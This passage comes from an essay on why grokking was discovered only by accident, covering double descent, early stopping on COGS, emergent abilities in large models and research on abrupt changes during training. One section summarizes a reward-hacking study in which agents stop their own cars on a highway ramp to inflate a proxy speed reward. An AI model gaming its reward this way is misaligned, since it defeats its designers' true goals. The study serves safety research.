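The closest published precursor came partly from OpenAI itself. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent both when they made networks larger and when they trained a single network for longer, and they called the second kind epoch-wise double descent.

Their clearest examples were image classifiers trained with some deliberately wrong labels. A classifier's error on new images fell while it learned general patterns, then rose while it fit the wrong labels. The error peaked at about the point where the classifier could fit nearly all its training data, and fell again with further training.

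Like grokking, epoch-wise double descent happens to a single network during training, and the network recovers after it seems to have overfitted. But the image classifiers were already far better than chance before their test error rose, so the second descent mostly reversed that rise. The second descent also began around the time the network fitted its training data, without the long delay seen in the division run.

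Grokking and double descent look more alike in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy. In the division run, the accuracy curve showed no double descent, but the validation loss did, with a very long stretch between the two drops. This is presumably why Jason Rute made the connection so quickly.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of Nakkiran's co-authors, so people at the company had known since 2019 that training past the point of overfitting could improve test performance. Even so, by both accounts of the forgotten run, nobody there decided to keep training a network that had memorized its training examples. This counts against the view that double descent made grokking an obvious next step, because the researchers best placed to take that step found grokking only by accident.

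### The same accident, two years earlier

In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI then working at Tesla, published a guide called *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. One of his last tips is to keep training when the validation loss seems to level off. He wrote that people are often tempted to stop at that point, but networks keep improving for a surprisingly long time. He had once accidentally left a model running over the winter break, and when he got back in January it was state of the art.

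Karpathy's anecdote closely resembles Power's story about the coworker on vacation. People evidently forget to stop runs often enough to have been surprised by the results at least twice. But Karpathy drew a practical tip from his experience. He doesn't name the task or show a curve, and a model whose validation loss is levelling off has usually learned something useful already. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that his model went from guessing to near perfection.

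The guide also recommends early stopping, which means ending training just as the model is about to overfit. A reader who followed all of Karpathy's advice would have kept training a network whose performance was slowly levelling off, but would have stopped training one that was overfitting, such as a network that had memorized half of an arithmetic table.

The writer Gwern Branwen lists Karpathy's guide in his *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, along with a June 2021 paper by Beyer and colleagues on the value of patience in training a small network to imitate a larger one. Both belong there in hindsight, and they show that some practitioners already believed in long training. That is a weaker belief than thinking a network that scores at chance might be worth training for another week.

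### A stopping rule that hid half the result

The best evidence that others were getting close is *The Devil is in the Detail*, a paper from Switzerland by Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (August 2021). It reported that researchers had badly underestimated how well transformers could do on tests of systematic generalization, which means applying known rules to longer inputs or new combinations.

One of these tests was COGS, a dataset by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which the network translates English sentences into logical formulas. It has 24,155 training sentences, 3,000 new sentences of the same kind for validation, and a generalization set of 21,000 sentences that combine familiar words and structures in unfamiliar ways. Kim and Linzen's transformer had scored 35% on the generalization set.

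Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, based on the validation sentences. Csordás and colleagues pointed out that any reasonable network gets nearly 100% on those sentences, so accuracy on them can't show whether the network is still improving on the harder ones. When Csordás's team switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, the score on the harder sentences rose to 65%. Their best revised model reached 81% after they also changed how the network scales the signals for words and their positions, kept the learning rate constant and dropped label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident answers.

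Their own runs on COGS lasted 50,000 steps, or about 265 epochs at their batch size of 128. Kim and Linzen checked the network every 500 steps and stopped training after five checks in a row, or 2,500 steps, without improvement. In some set-ups, the network this rule would have selected had less than half the accuracy on the generalization set that it eventually reached.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the original result was unstable. With early stopping on, changing the random seed in Kim and Linzen's code from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%. But the team saw a similar effect on another dataset, PCFG, in which the network carries out instructions such as copying or reversing a list of symbols. With about 237 epochs of training, instead of the 25 earlier researchers had used, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer sequences and from 72% to 87%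 on new combinations.

They also ran into the misleading loss curve. On COGS, loss and accuracy on the generalization set both rose during training. On PCFG, the loss went through a double descent while accuracy climbed steadily. On a third dataset, where the network turns questions into database queries, they found the cause: loss on the examples it never got right was rising faster than loss on the others was falling. They advised judging networks by accuracy, not loss. Following that advice on the division run would have avoided one wrong signal, but accuracy was flat for so long that it would not have encouraged anyone to continue either.

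They seem not to have known about grokking. They submitted the paper on 17 May 2021, ten days after the workshop. By their own figures, a single run on COGS took 17 hours or more, and they trained most configurations five times on five datasets, so they had very probably started before the workshop opened. They could have come across the OpenAI paper, since Csordás and Schmidhuber had a paper at the same ICLR. But they don't cite it, although they cite Nakkiran and colleagues on double descent and added references to work from June and August. A paper on networks that generalize long after overfitting would have supported their argument.

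They almost certainly found independently, and at nearly the same time, that a standard stopping rule was hiding much of what transformers could learn. That lesson looks like a multiple in Merton's terms, though the leap from chance to near-perfect accuracy does not, at least on this evidence.

### The wrong rule for asking questions

In related work, researchers have studied whether networks learn that sentences have structure beyond word order. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front because it belongs to the main verb: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would give the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

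A network can learn to turn a statement into a question with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, or a hierarchical rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Both rules give the right answer for "The dog will chase the cat that can swim". Researchers train networks only on examples like this, then test them on sentences where the rules give different answers. A network that gets those right has learned the hierarchical rule.

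Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small transformers for up to 100 epochs with early stopping. On new sentences of the familiar kind, every type of network they tried averaged at least 95% accuracy. On the sentences that separate the two rules, the transformers chose the right first word in only 0.03% of cases (the median of ten runs), the worst result of any network type. Picking one of the two auxiliaries at random would have given 50%, so the transformers had learned the linear rule almost perfectly. They also showed no hierarchical preference on the other tasks, which involved verb tense, negation and words like "himself".

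Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) got similar results in English and German in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. Transformers trained from scratch chose the right word in 4 to 7% of cases, both for questions and for turning active sentences into passive ones. Networks first trained on large amounts of ordinary text scored 59 to 100%. Mueller and colleagues concluded that a network needs this exposure to language before it will prefer the hierarchical rule.

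A year later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch on the question task for 300,000 steps, with ten random starting points for each network depth. At the best depth, accuracy on the decisive sentences averaged roughly 80%, and several runs came close to 100%. They called this structural grokking and attributed the earlier failures mainly to stopping training too early. They also found that networks with very few or very many layers rarely succeeded, and noted that the earlier teams had used networks at those extremes.

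Murty and colleagues knew about grokking and named their result after it, so this isn't an independent rediscovery. It would still be important if it showed that Petty and Frank would have found late generalization themselves with a different stopping rule. One reason to doubt this is that Murty and colleagues report an average of under 40% on questions at the point where early stopping would have ended training. If the true figure was anywhere near that, their networks were already doing far better than Petty and Frank's, which scored 0.03%, and something besides training time must have differed.

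In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective was a likely reason for the differing results. Petty and Frank, and Mueller and colleagues, had used sequence-to-sequence training, in which the loss counts only the words of the answer. Murty and colleagues had used language modeling, in which the network predicts every word of the original sentence and the question. When Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with each method for 300,000 steps, language modeling gave about 75% accuracy on the decisive questions, with the delay that Murty and colleagues had described. With sequence-to-sequence training, none of the five runs on this task reached 100%, and varying the network's size did not help.

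Petty and Frank's networks would therefore probably still have failed if they had been trained for much longer. Early stopping seems to have done little harm in their case, whereas it did a great deal on COGS. Which training run counts as longer also depends on whether length is measured in steps or in passes through the data. At the batch size Ahuja and colleagues used, 300,000 steps is only 24 passes, fewer than the 100 that Petty and Frank allowed.

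### Why these are near misses

In the grokking paper, the validation equations are the same kind as the training equations. On COGS and the question task, the networks improved late on sentences of a different kind from those in the training data. They did well early on new sentences of the familiar kind, so they had already generalized in the sense measured in the grokking paper, without a long delay.

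The networks had also learned different things before they generalized. A network that has memorized half of a division table has no rule to apply to the rest, whereas one that has learned to move the first auxiliary has a rule that fits its training data, and nothing in those data directly favors another.

Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules inside their networks by switching off attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words. They used 100 of the decisive sentences to choose which heads to keep. At step 15,000 the whole network got only 30% of such sentences right, but they found a part of it that got 100%. Another part followed the linear rule every time. The same method found neither rule in untrained networks, so the method itself had not created them.

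The part with the right rule appeared at around step 9,000, when the whole network was still at about 5%. This is like the hidden progress that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in modular addition, except that weight decay removed the memorized answers in the addition network, whereas here the linear rule could still be found at the end of training. When Ahuja and colleagues made a small change to the data, adding 10,000 sentences that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule, and the network generalized within a few thousand steps, much sooner than before.

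None of the earlier or neighbouring results combines all the features of the OpenAI one:

| Work | What increases | Performance on the test examples before the rise | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron theory, 1990 | Number of training examples | Partly correct | Same kind as training |
| Epoch-wise double descent, 2019 | Training time | Well above chance | Same kind as training |
| Csordás and colleagues, 2021 | Training time | Partly correct | Different kind |
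| Murty and colleagues, 2023 | Training time | Under 40% on questions, partly through a wrong rule | Different kind |
| Power and colleagues, 2021 | Training time | About chance | Same kind as training |

These differences affect how surprising each result was. An increase from 35% to 65% suggests that somebody tuned the original network badly, and Csordás and colleagues presented it that way, as one of several simple tricks. It would not have led them to ask what a network is doing during a long period when it appears to learn nothing. To see such a period, they would have needed a task where the score starts very low and stays there. PCFG, with its exact operations on symbols, came close, but its training set had about 80,000 examples and the network already got half of the harder cases right.

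### Where longer training does harm

By late 2021, a researcher could have concluded from several sources that networks should be trained for longer than usual. Anyone who drew that lesson would have been more likely to discover grokking independently. But the lesson isn't true in general, and researchers who tested it on other tasks could have concluded the opposite.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026), Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues studied how language models handle texts longer than those they trained on. They trained transformers with 400 million weights on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested them on finding information in passages two to four times as long. With weight decay, performance peaked between steps 12,000 and 28,000, then declined until the models could no longer handle the longer texts at all. Without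 weight decay, the peak came later, at step 44,000, and was 55% higher, but the score fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training.

Vasylenko and colleagues suggest the cause is a kind of overfitting to the length of the training passages. They reduced it substantially with dropout, but only when they applied it at the right place in the network. Like COGS and the question task, this test uses a different kind of data from the training data, but here early stopping would have helped. Weight decay, which makes models generalize sooner on the small tables, makes these models lose their generalization to long texts sooner.

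## Would tests of large models' capabilities have found it?

The researchers in these near misses trained their own networks and chose when to stop. People who test large models for new abilities usually work with models that someone else has finished training. They give the models a fixed set of questions and plot the scores against the number of parameters (weights), the computation used in training, or the release date. A jump is a run of scores near chance followed by a steep rise.

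### The arithmetic jump

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI researchers tested several sizes of the model on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one, and only an exact answer counted. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, picked out the curve for three-digit addition:

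| Parameters | Sums answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion (every version) | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The largest model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the curve can't show how sudden the improvement between them was.

The OpenAI researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums. They searched its training text for the 2,000 addition problems, in two written forms, and found only 17 of them. Its wrong answers often came from slips such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. So GPT-3 was generalizing, in much the same sense as a network that has grokked, but we can't tell from its score when in training it learned to do so.

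Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied such curves out of concern for safety. A model's loss on general text falls predictably as models get larger, but its skill at a particular task can change abruptly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. If the ability to add can appear suddenly in a larger model, so can a harmful ability. This is threat-directed research, in which researchers choose their questions based on a particular failure they fear. They were worried about the next, larger model, so size was the natural thing to vary.

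They also knew about grokking, which a footnote describes as similar behavior that occurs while a single model trains, rather than as models get larger. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, later led the work on how a small transformer does addition after it has grokked. So by 2022 some evaluators knew about grokking and could no longer have discovered it independently.

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, appeared the same year. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, its creators proposed two measures for sorting tasks, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", the second of which is high when performance leaps at a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give a formula from BIG-bench for finding possible jumps:

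emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared differences between neighboring models)

The emergence score is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. If five models of increasing size score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the range is 80 and the typical step is 20, so the emergence score is 4. If they score 1, 2, 3, 8 and 80%, the emergence score is about 22. The formula uses only final scores, so an evaluator can apply it to hundreds of tasks without knowing how the models were trained.

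Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities and gave the definition that most later work uses. On BIG-bench arithmetic, GPT-3's scores jumped at 13 billion parameters, while those of Google's LaMDA stayed near zero until 68 billion. Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against training computation, but plots against model size look much the same because larger models usually get more computation. They also note that many developers train every size of a model on the same number of examples. One can therefore learn little from the curves about what would happen if a smaller model were trained for longer.

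In one of their cases, the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about ten times the training computation of the 62-billion version. Because a larger model solved the problem, nobody needed to consider whether a model that had stopped improving might start again with further training.

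### When the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If the right answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
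| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model whose accuracy on single digits rises steadily from 50% to 80% still looks almost useless on ten-digit answers. Going from 80% to 99% raises its share of fully correct answers from about one in nine to nine in ten. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast, because a model with 50% accuracy per digit would get about two of 2,000 problems right, but probably none of 100.

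The same calculation works for GPT-3's three-digit sums. If every answer had exactly three digits, whole-answer scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to single-digit scores of under 22%, about 43% and about 93%. That is still a big improvement, but it no longer looks like an ability appearing from nowhere. (Some sums have a fourth digit, and errors are not really independent, so these figures are rough.)

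Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted how many pieces of each answer needed correcting, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more problems, even the small models beat chance. They found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-bench. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

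Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. But they thought this was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since it ignores how much probability the model gave the right option. When they scored the answers using that probability, LaMDA's jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

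In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak accepted the calculation but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. Jump height increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because one wrong step ruins the result. People often can't break a task into simpler parts until they have seen a model do it, so a smooth measure may not be available when they need to forecast.

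Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is convincing for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it doesn't cover every case, and they never claimed that real jumps are impossible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of jumps on a smooth measure. It tracked the probability that language models assigned to the correct next word or symbol, which still rose abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents both the emergent abilities and the objection to them.

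Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains very little about grokking. In Power and colleagues' experiments each answer is a single symbol, so a correct answer doesn't depend on getting several digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to use a smoother measure than accuracy would also have misled an evaluator. In the division run, that measure was the validation loss, which got worse until about step 100,000 and would have given even less reason than the accuracy score to continue training.

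### What a test of a finished model leaves out

Most of what makes grokking visible happens before an evaluator receives the model.

| What an experiment needs to show grokking | What an evaluator of a finished model usually has |
|---|---|
| A small, fixed set of examples that the network goes over thousands of times | A model trained on a huge body of text that the developer chose |
| A record that the network got its training examples right early on | No training scores, and often no access to the training data |
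| Suitable weight decay, or a very long run | Settings that the developer has already fixed |
| Tests throughout the run | One round of tests after the run |
| Unseen problems of the same kind, with exact answers | The same, at least in arithmetic |

Only the last row is a good match, and GPT-3's arithmetic shows how much the other rows matter. In the division run, researchers could compare the network's accuracy on the half of the division table it trained on with its accuracy on the other half. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them. GPT-3 had not demonstrably mastered one set of sums while failing on the rest, so evaluators had no gap to notice.

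The difficulty remains even when researchers know about grokking. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites the grokking paper among possible explanations of emergent abilities. Its results are consistent with a phase transition, but it covers too few model sizes to establish whether there is one. Testing a wider range of finished models would give a better curve, but it would not show how abilities change during training.

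Evaluators also cannot easily find out which part of a developer's training gave a model an ability. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in design as possible reasons, but noted that nobody had tested each difference separately, because doing so would cost too much.

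Researchers have since developed more sophisticated methods, including forecasting abilities from a model's loss during training or from its performance on substitute tasks, as the survey by Berti and colleagues describes. These forecasts could give earlier warning of a jump, but a forecast based on loss would have failed on the division run.

### ARC-AGI-3

Some of the steepest recent jumps appear when models' scores are arranged by release date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that people could solve all the test's environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, the best models could complete most of the test.

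The March and November scores come from different models. A later model might succeed because of its size, training data, training method or the amount of reasoning it does before answering. Its ability might have grown steadily throughout training or appeared near the end, and any of these possibilities could produce the same final score.

A model's score can even jump with no further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the largest GPT-3 model got 4% of four-digit additions right when the prompt contained no solved problems, and about 25% when it contained some. If an evaluator tested one model without solved problems and a later model with them, a plot of scores by release date would make the effect of the prompt look like progress between models.

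### Testing many checkpoints

To explain a jump, an evaluator would have to study more than finished models. One option is to test checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. The Pythia family of language models, released in 2023, includes 154 checkpoints for each training run.

Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. One task was to supply the next number in a repeating sequence. To find when a model first succeeded, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarded the half that could not contain the first success and repeated this with the other half. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

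The models learned the task abruptly, at different points in different runs, and larger ones tended to learn it sooner. All 20 runs at the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller models still failed when training ended. A plot of final scores against size would therefore partly reflect which models had learned the task before training ended.

So an evaluator with access to checkpoints had a good chance of discovering sudden learning during training. But Baherwani and colleagues point out that abrupt learning is a sudden drop in the training loss, whereas grokking comes after the training loss has levelled off near its minimum. A model that is still learning from its training text has not reached that point. Evaluators can only test the checkpoints that exist, and developers have little reason to keep training a large model long after it has fitted its data. Testing checkpoints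 would probably have led to important findings about training, but probably not to grokking.

### Building a small model of the jump

The more promising option is to reproduce the jump in networks small enough to train from scratch. Wei and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in 2022, in which researchers would build an artificial task from several simpler ones and measure how performance on each improved with scale. This would have given evaluators control over the data and the length of training. But the experiment was meant to explain why performance jumps as models get larger, so evaluators would most likely have varied model size and kept the training time fixed.

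GPT-3's results also raised the question of why longer numbers are harder to add, which several follow-up studies took up. The largest model got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit, about 25% on four-digit and about 10% on five-digit. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) gave GPT-2, a smaller language model, further training on arithmetic with the numbers split into digits. GPT-2 then did well on the four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had mostly got wrong. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined addition in Gemma-2-2b, a fully trained Google model, and looked for changes in its method as the numbers got longer. "Phase transition" here means a change as the number of digits increases, not as the model grows or trains.

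*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), which also tested GPT-3, came closer to the right amount of data. The researchers trained a model on only 1,920 addition problems, 0.6% of their dataset, and it reached 68% accuracy. But the model had already been trained on ordinary text, and the study came out in August, three months after the workshop on grokking.

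Even researchers who set out to explain emergence with small networks can easily miss the conditions for grokking. Besides testing Pythia, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks. In one, each of 16 output bits depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, as the network learned which bits mattered for one output after another. They generated the inputs at random instead of withholding part of a small table, so the experiment was not designed to show a gap between memorizing and generalizing. They also described some of the harder versions as unlearnable after 10,000 steps. That cutoff was reasonable for their purpose, but it would have ended the division run 90,000 steps before the first clear sign of generalization.

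To find grokking this way, an evaluator would have needed to train a network on only part of a small table and continue after it had memorized that part. Burda and Edwards reportedly asked how many sums a model has to be shown, which leads naturally to the first choice. They worked at OpenAI, which had published GPT-3's arithmetic scores in May 2020, about nine months before the workshop's submission deadline. Those scores may have prompted their question, but the timing alone is poor evidence for that.

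The second choice is harder to explain without an accident or an unusually long training limit. An evaluator trying to reproduce GPT-3's success would have treated a network stuck at chance as a failed reproduction and tried a larger network or more data. More data would often have fixed the failure, but it would also have removed the delay. Any single project of this kind would therefore probably have missed grokking. If many teams had trained small networks on arithmetic over several years, the chance that at least one set a long enough limit would have been much higher. That would have depended far more on how the teams trained their networks than on the tests that first showed the jump.

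## Would research on sudden changes during training have found it?

Some researchers who study abrupt changes train the networks themselves and measure them throughout the run. Unlike evaluators, they can choose the data, hold some of it back and decide when to stop, so they would have faced no practical obstacle to finding grokking. Three studies from 2022 show what such researchers were doing. Two, on reward hacking and on induction heads, were threat-directed or close to it. The third, on a puzzle about odd and even numbers, came from people interested in the theory of learning.

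### Reward hacking

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in a simulated world and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something similar, called a proxy. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

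The team wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them separately on the true goal. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

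In four of the nine tasks, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues called these drops phase transitions. Like the emergent abilities in GPT-3, they are jumps across model sizes. The team varied the length of training only as a check, on the Atari game, where the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then fell as training continued. This experiment most resembled the forgotten run at OpenAI, but it had the opposite result, since longer training made the agent worse at what its designers wanted.

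The design could not separate memorization from later generalization because the agent gathers new experience by acting in the simulator, which leaves no fixed set of examples to memorize and no validation set. The gap between high proxy reward and low true reward has a different cause from the gap between high training accuracy and low validation accuracy, though the plots look a little alike. The agent earns the reward it is trained on by keeping the cars stopped, so more training gives it no reason to move them. By contrast, a network that has memorized half of a division table is training on correct answers, and the rule for division fits those answers as well as the memorized list does.

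The next step in this research would not have led toward grokking either. Pan and colleagues proposed catching reward hacking by comparing an agent's actions with a trusted agent's, and tested several simple detectors, each of which did poorly on at least one task. Researchers would improve those detectors by studying what trained agents do, which doesn't require leaving training running.

### Induction heads

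Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic watched training much more closely in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They said they wanted to understand the inner workings of networks well enough to be confident in their safety. Like Ganguli and colleagues, they worried that dangerous behavior could appear abruptly, and gave reward hacking as an example.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" before, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Models with these heads predict later words in a text better than earlier ones, which researchers call in-context learning.

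The team measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. This means that a typical model at first gave the correct 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, and later about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump, which Chris Olah, one of the authors, had first spotted in a two-layer model.

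The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is good for small models. One-layer models never showed the jump, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that an induction head could form in a single layer, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it sooner. Removing the heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion weights, the evidence was mostly correlational.

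The team studied 34 models and saved 200 snapshots of each of the small ones, far more than needed to see grokking. But no model trained on the same text twice, so the training loss already measured performance on unseen text, and there was no separate stage of memorization for the snapshots to show. The jump also came very early, in the first 1 to 2% of training for the large models. Training one of these models for another week would probably not have changed its in-context learning score.

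### A puzzle with fresh examples

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, chose a task that makes sudden learning almost unavoidable. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of n random bits and must predict whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which k bits count. With 50 bits, of which three count, there are 19,600 possible trios. A network that has found two of the right bits scores the same as one that has found none, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time.

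In the main experiments, the networks saw new random examples at every step. Most of them scored at chance for a long time and then quickly reached perfect accuracy. This happened with 15 network designs, on strings of 10 to 30 bits. Given a suitable learning rate, each design solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials.

Barak and colleagues found that the networks made steady progress during training that didn't show up in either loss or accuracy. If the networks had been searching at random until they hit on the right bits, a few should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. At the starting weights, the average push that training gives to a weight differs slightly between the right bits and the others. Roughly, after t steps this push has moved a weight by βt, while random variation between batches has moved it by about σ√t.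 The first quantity grows faster, so it eventually becomes larger. If β is a hundredth of σ, the two are equal after 10,000 steps. The loss hardly improves until the weights on the right bits have outgrown all the others.

For a simplified network, the team proved how lopsided the curve must be. If T(ε) is the time at which the error first falls to ε, then for k of at least 3

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2))

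Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so T(0.49) is when the network first does slightly better than guessing. When k is 4, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On long strings, the error stays close to 0.5 for nearly all the time before the network becomes perfect.

This resembles the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition, but the plateau differs from the one in grokking. Because the network trains on fresh examples, it has memorized nothing, and its training accuracy is at chance, like its test accuracy. Somebody watching the run would conclude that the problem was too hard for the network and would have no reason to suspect overfitting.

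### The same puzzle with a small, fixed sample

In a parity task, each answer carries one bit of information, so 15 examples could in principle be enough to single out one trio among 19,600, but a network takes thousands of steps to find it. When every step uses new examples, a long run also uses a lot of data, so the experiment can't show whether the network needed the steps or the data. In a smaller set of experiments, Barak and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units repeatedly on a fixed sample, varying the sample size and the strength of weight decay.

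The networks did about as well on new examples as on the training ones when the training sample was large, and failed on new examples when it was very small. With samples in between, they fitted the training sample first and became accurate on new examples only after many more steps, which the paper reports seeing reliably. Stronger weight decay let networks generalize from smaller samples, but when it was too strong, they could not learn at all.

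This design does separate memorization from generalization, and it produced grokking in a non-transformer network on a task other than modular arithmetic. The paper presents the result as preliminary. It shows training curves but doesn't report how the length of the delay depends on the sample size, which Power and colleagues had reported for S5.

### Who already knew

Barak and colleagues recognized the effect as grokking, and they cite the grokking paper in their introduction. Boaz Barak had also co-written the 2019 paper on double descent, so he had known for years that a network can improve after it has overfitted.

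Both safety studies are linked to an essay published on 11 January 2022, *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022). In it, Steinhardt argued that quantitative increases in AI often produce new kinds of behavior, sometimes abruptly, and that people who forecast AI by extending current trends should expect to be surprised. Grokking was one of his main examples, as evidence that a single model can change abruptly when it trains for longer. He also mentioned a study of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which picked up many chess concepts at around step 32,000 of its training. Steinhardt dated grokking to 2021, which suggests that he knew of it from the workshop or from somebody who had been there.

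| Experiments | Published | Training data | Could they separate memorizing from generalizing? | Evidence that the team knew of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | January 2022 | New experience from a simulator | No | None in the paper, but Steinhardt wrote about it the same month |
| Olsson and colleagues | March 2022 | New text at every step | No | They call grokking the closest known parallel to their result |
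| Barak and colleagues, main experiments | July 2022 | New examples at every step | No | They cite the grokking paper |
| Barak and colleagues, small samples | July 2022 | A fixed sample, used repeatedly | Yes | They name the result after it |

Olsson and colleagues also refer readers to Steinhardt's essay for a general discussion of abrupt changes. So the accident at OpenAI influenced writing about AI risk, which in turn influenced research on abrupt changes. Researchers also carried this influence from one project to another. Neel Nanda co-wrote the induction heads paper, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, contributed a replication to it. Later in 2022 the two published an analysis of grokking, which Barak and colleagues cite in support of their own analysis.

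For this reason, none of these studies can count as an independent rediscovery. Anyone who had read the grokking paper knew that a network stuck at chance might be worth training for thousands more steps, which is what the forgotten run had shown. Barak and colleagues had their own good reason to train on small samples, and they might have kept going long enough without having heard of grokking, but we can't tell from their paper. A missing citation is also weak evidence of independence. Pan and colleagues never mention grokking, although at least one of them knew about it by the time their paper came out.

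Later experiments are still useful evidence about how easily grokking appears once somebody has made the right choices, and on parity it seems to appear easily. But it remains uncertain whether anyone would have made those choices.

### An objection to Steinhardt's essay

Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about the future of AI, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. Engineering extends measured trends, while Philosophy relies more on abstract argument. He thought abrupt changes were a reason to use more Philosophy alongside Engineering.

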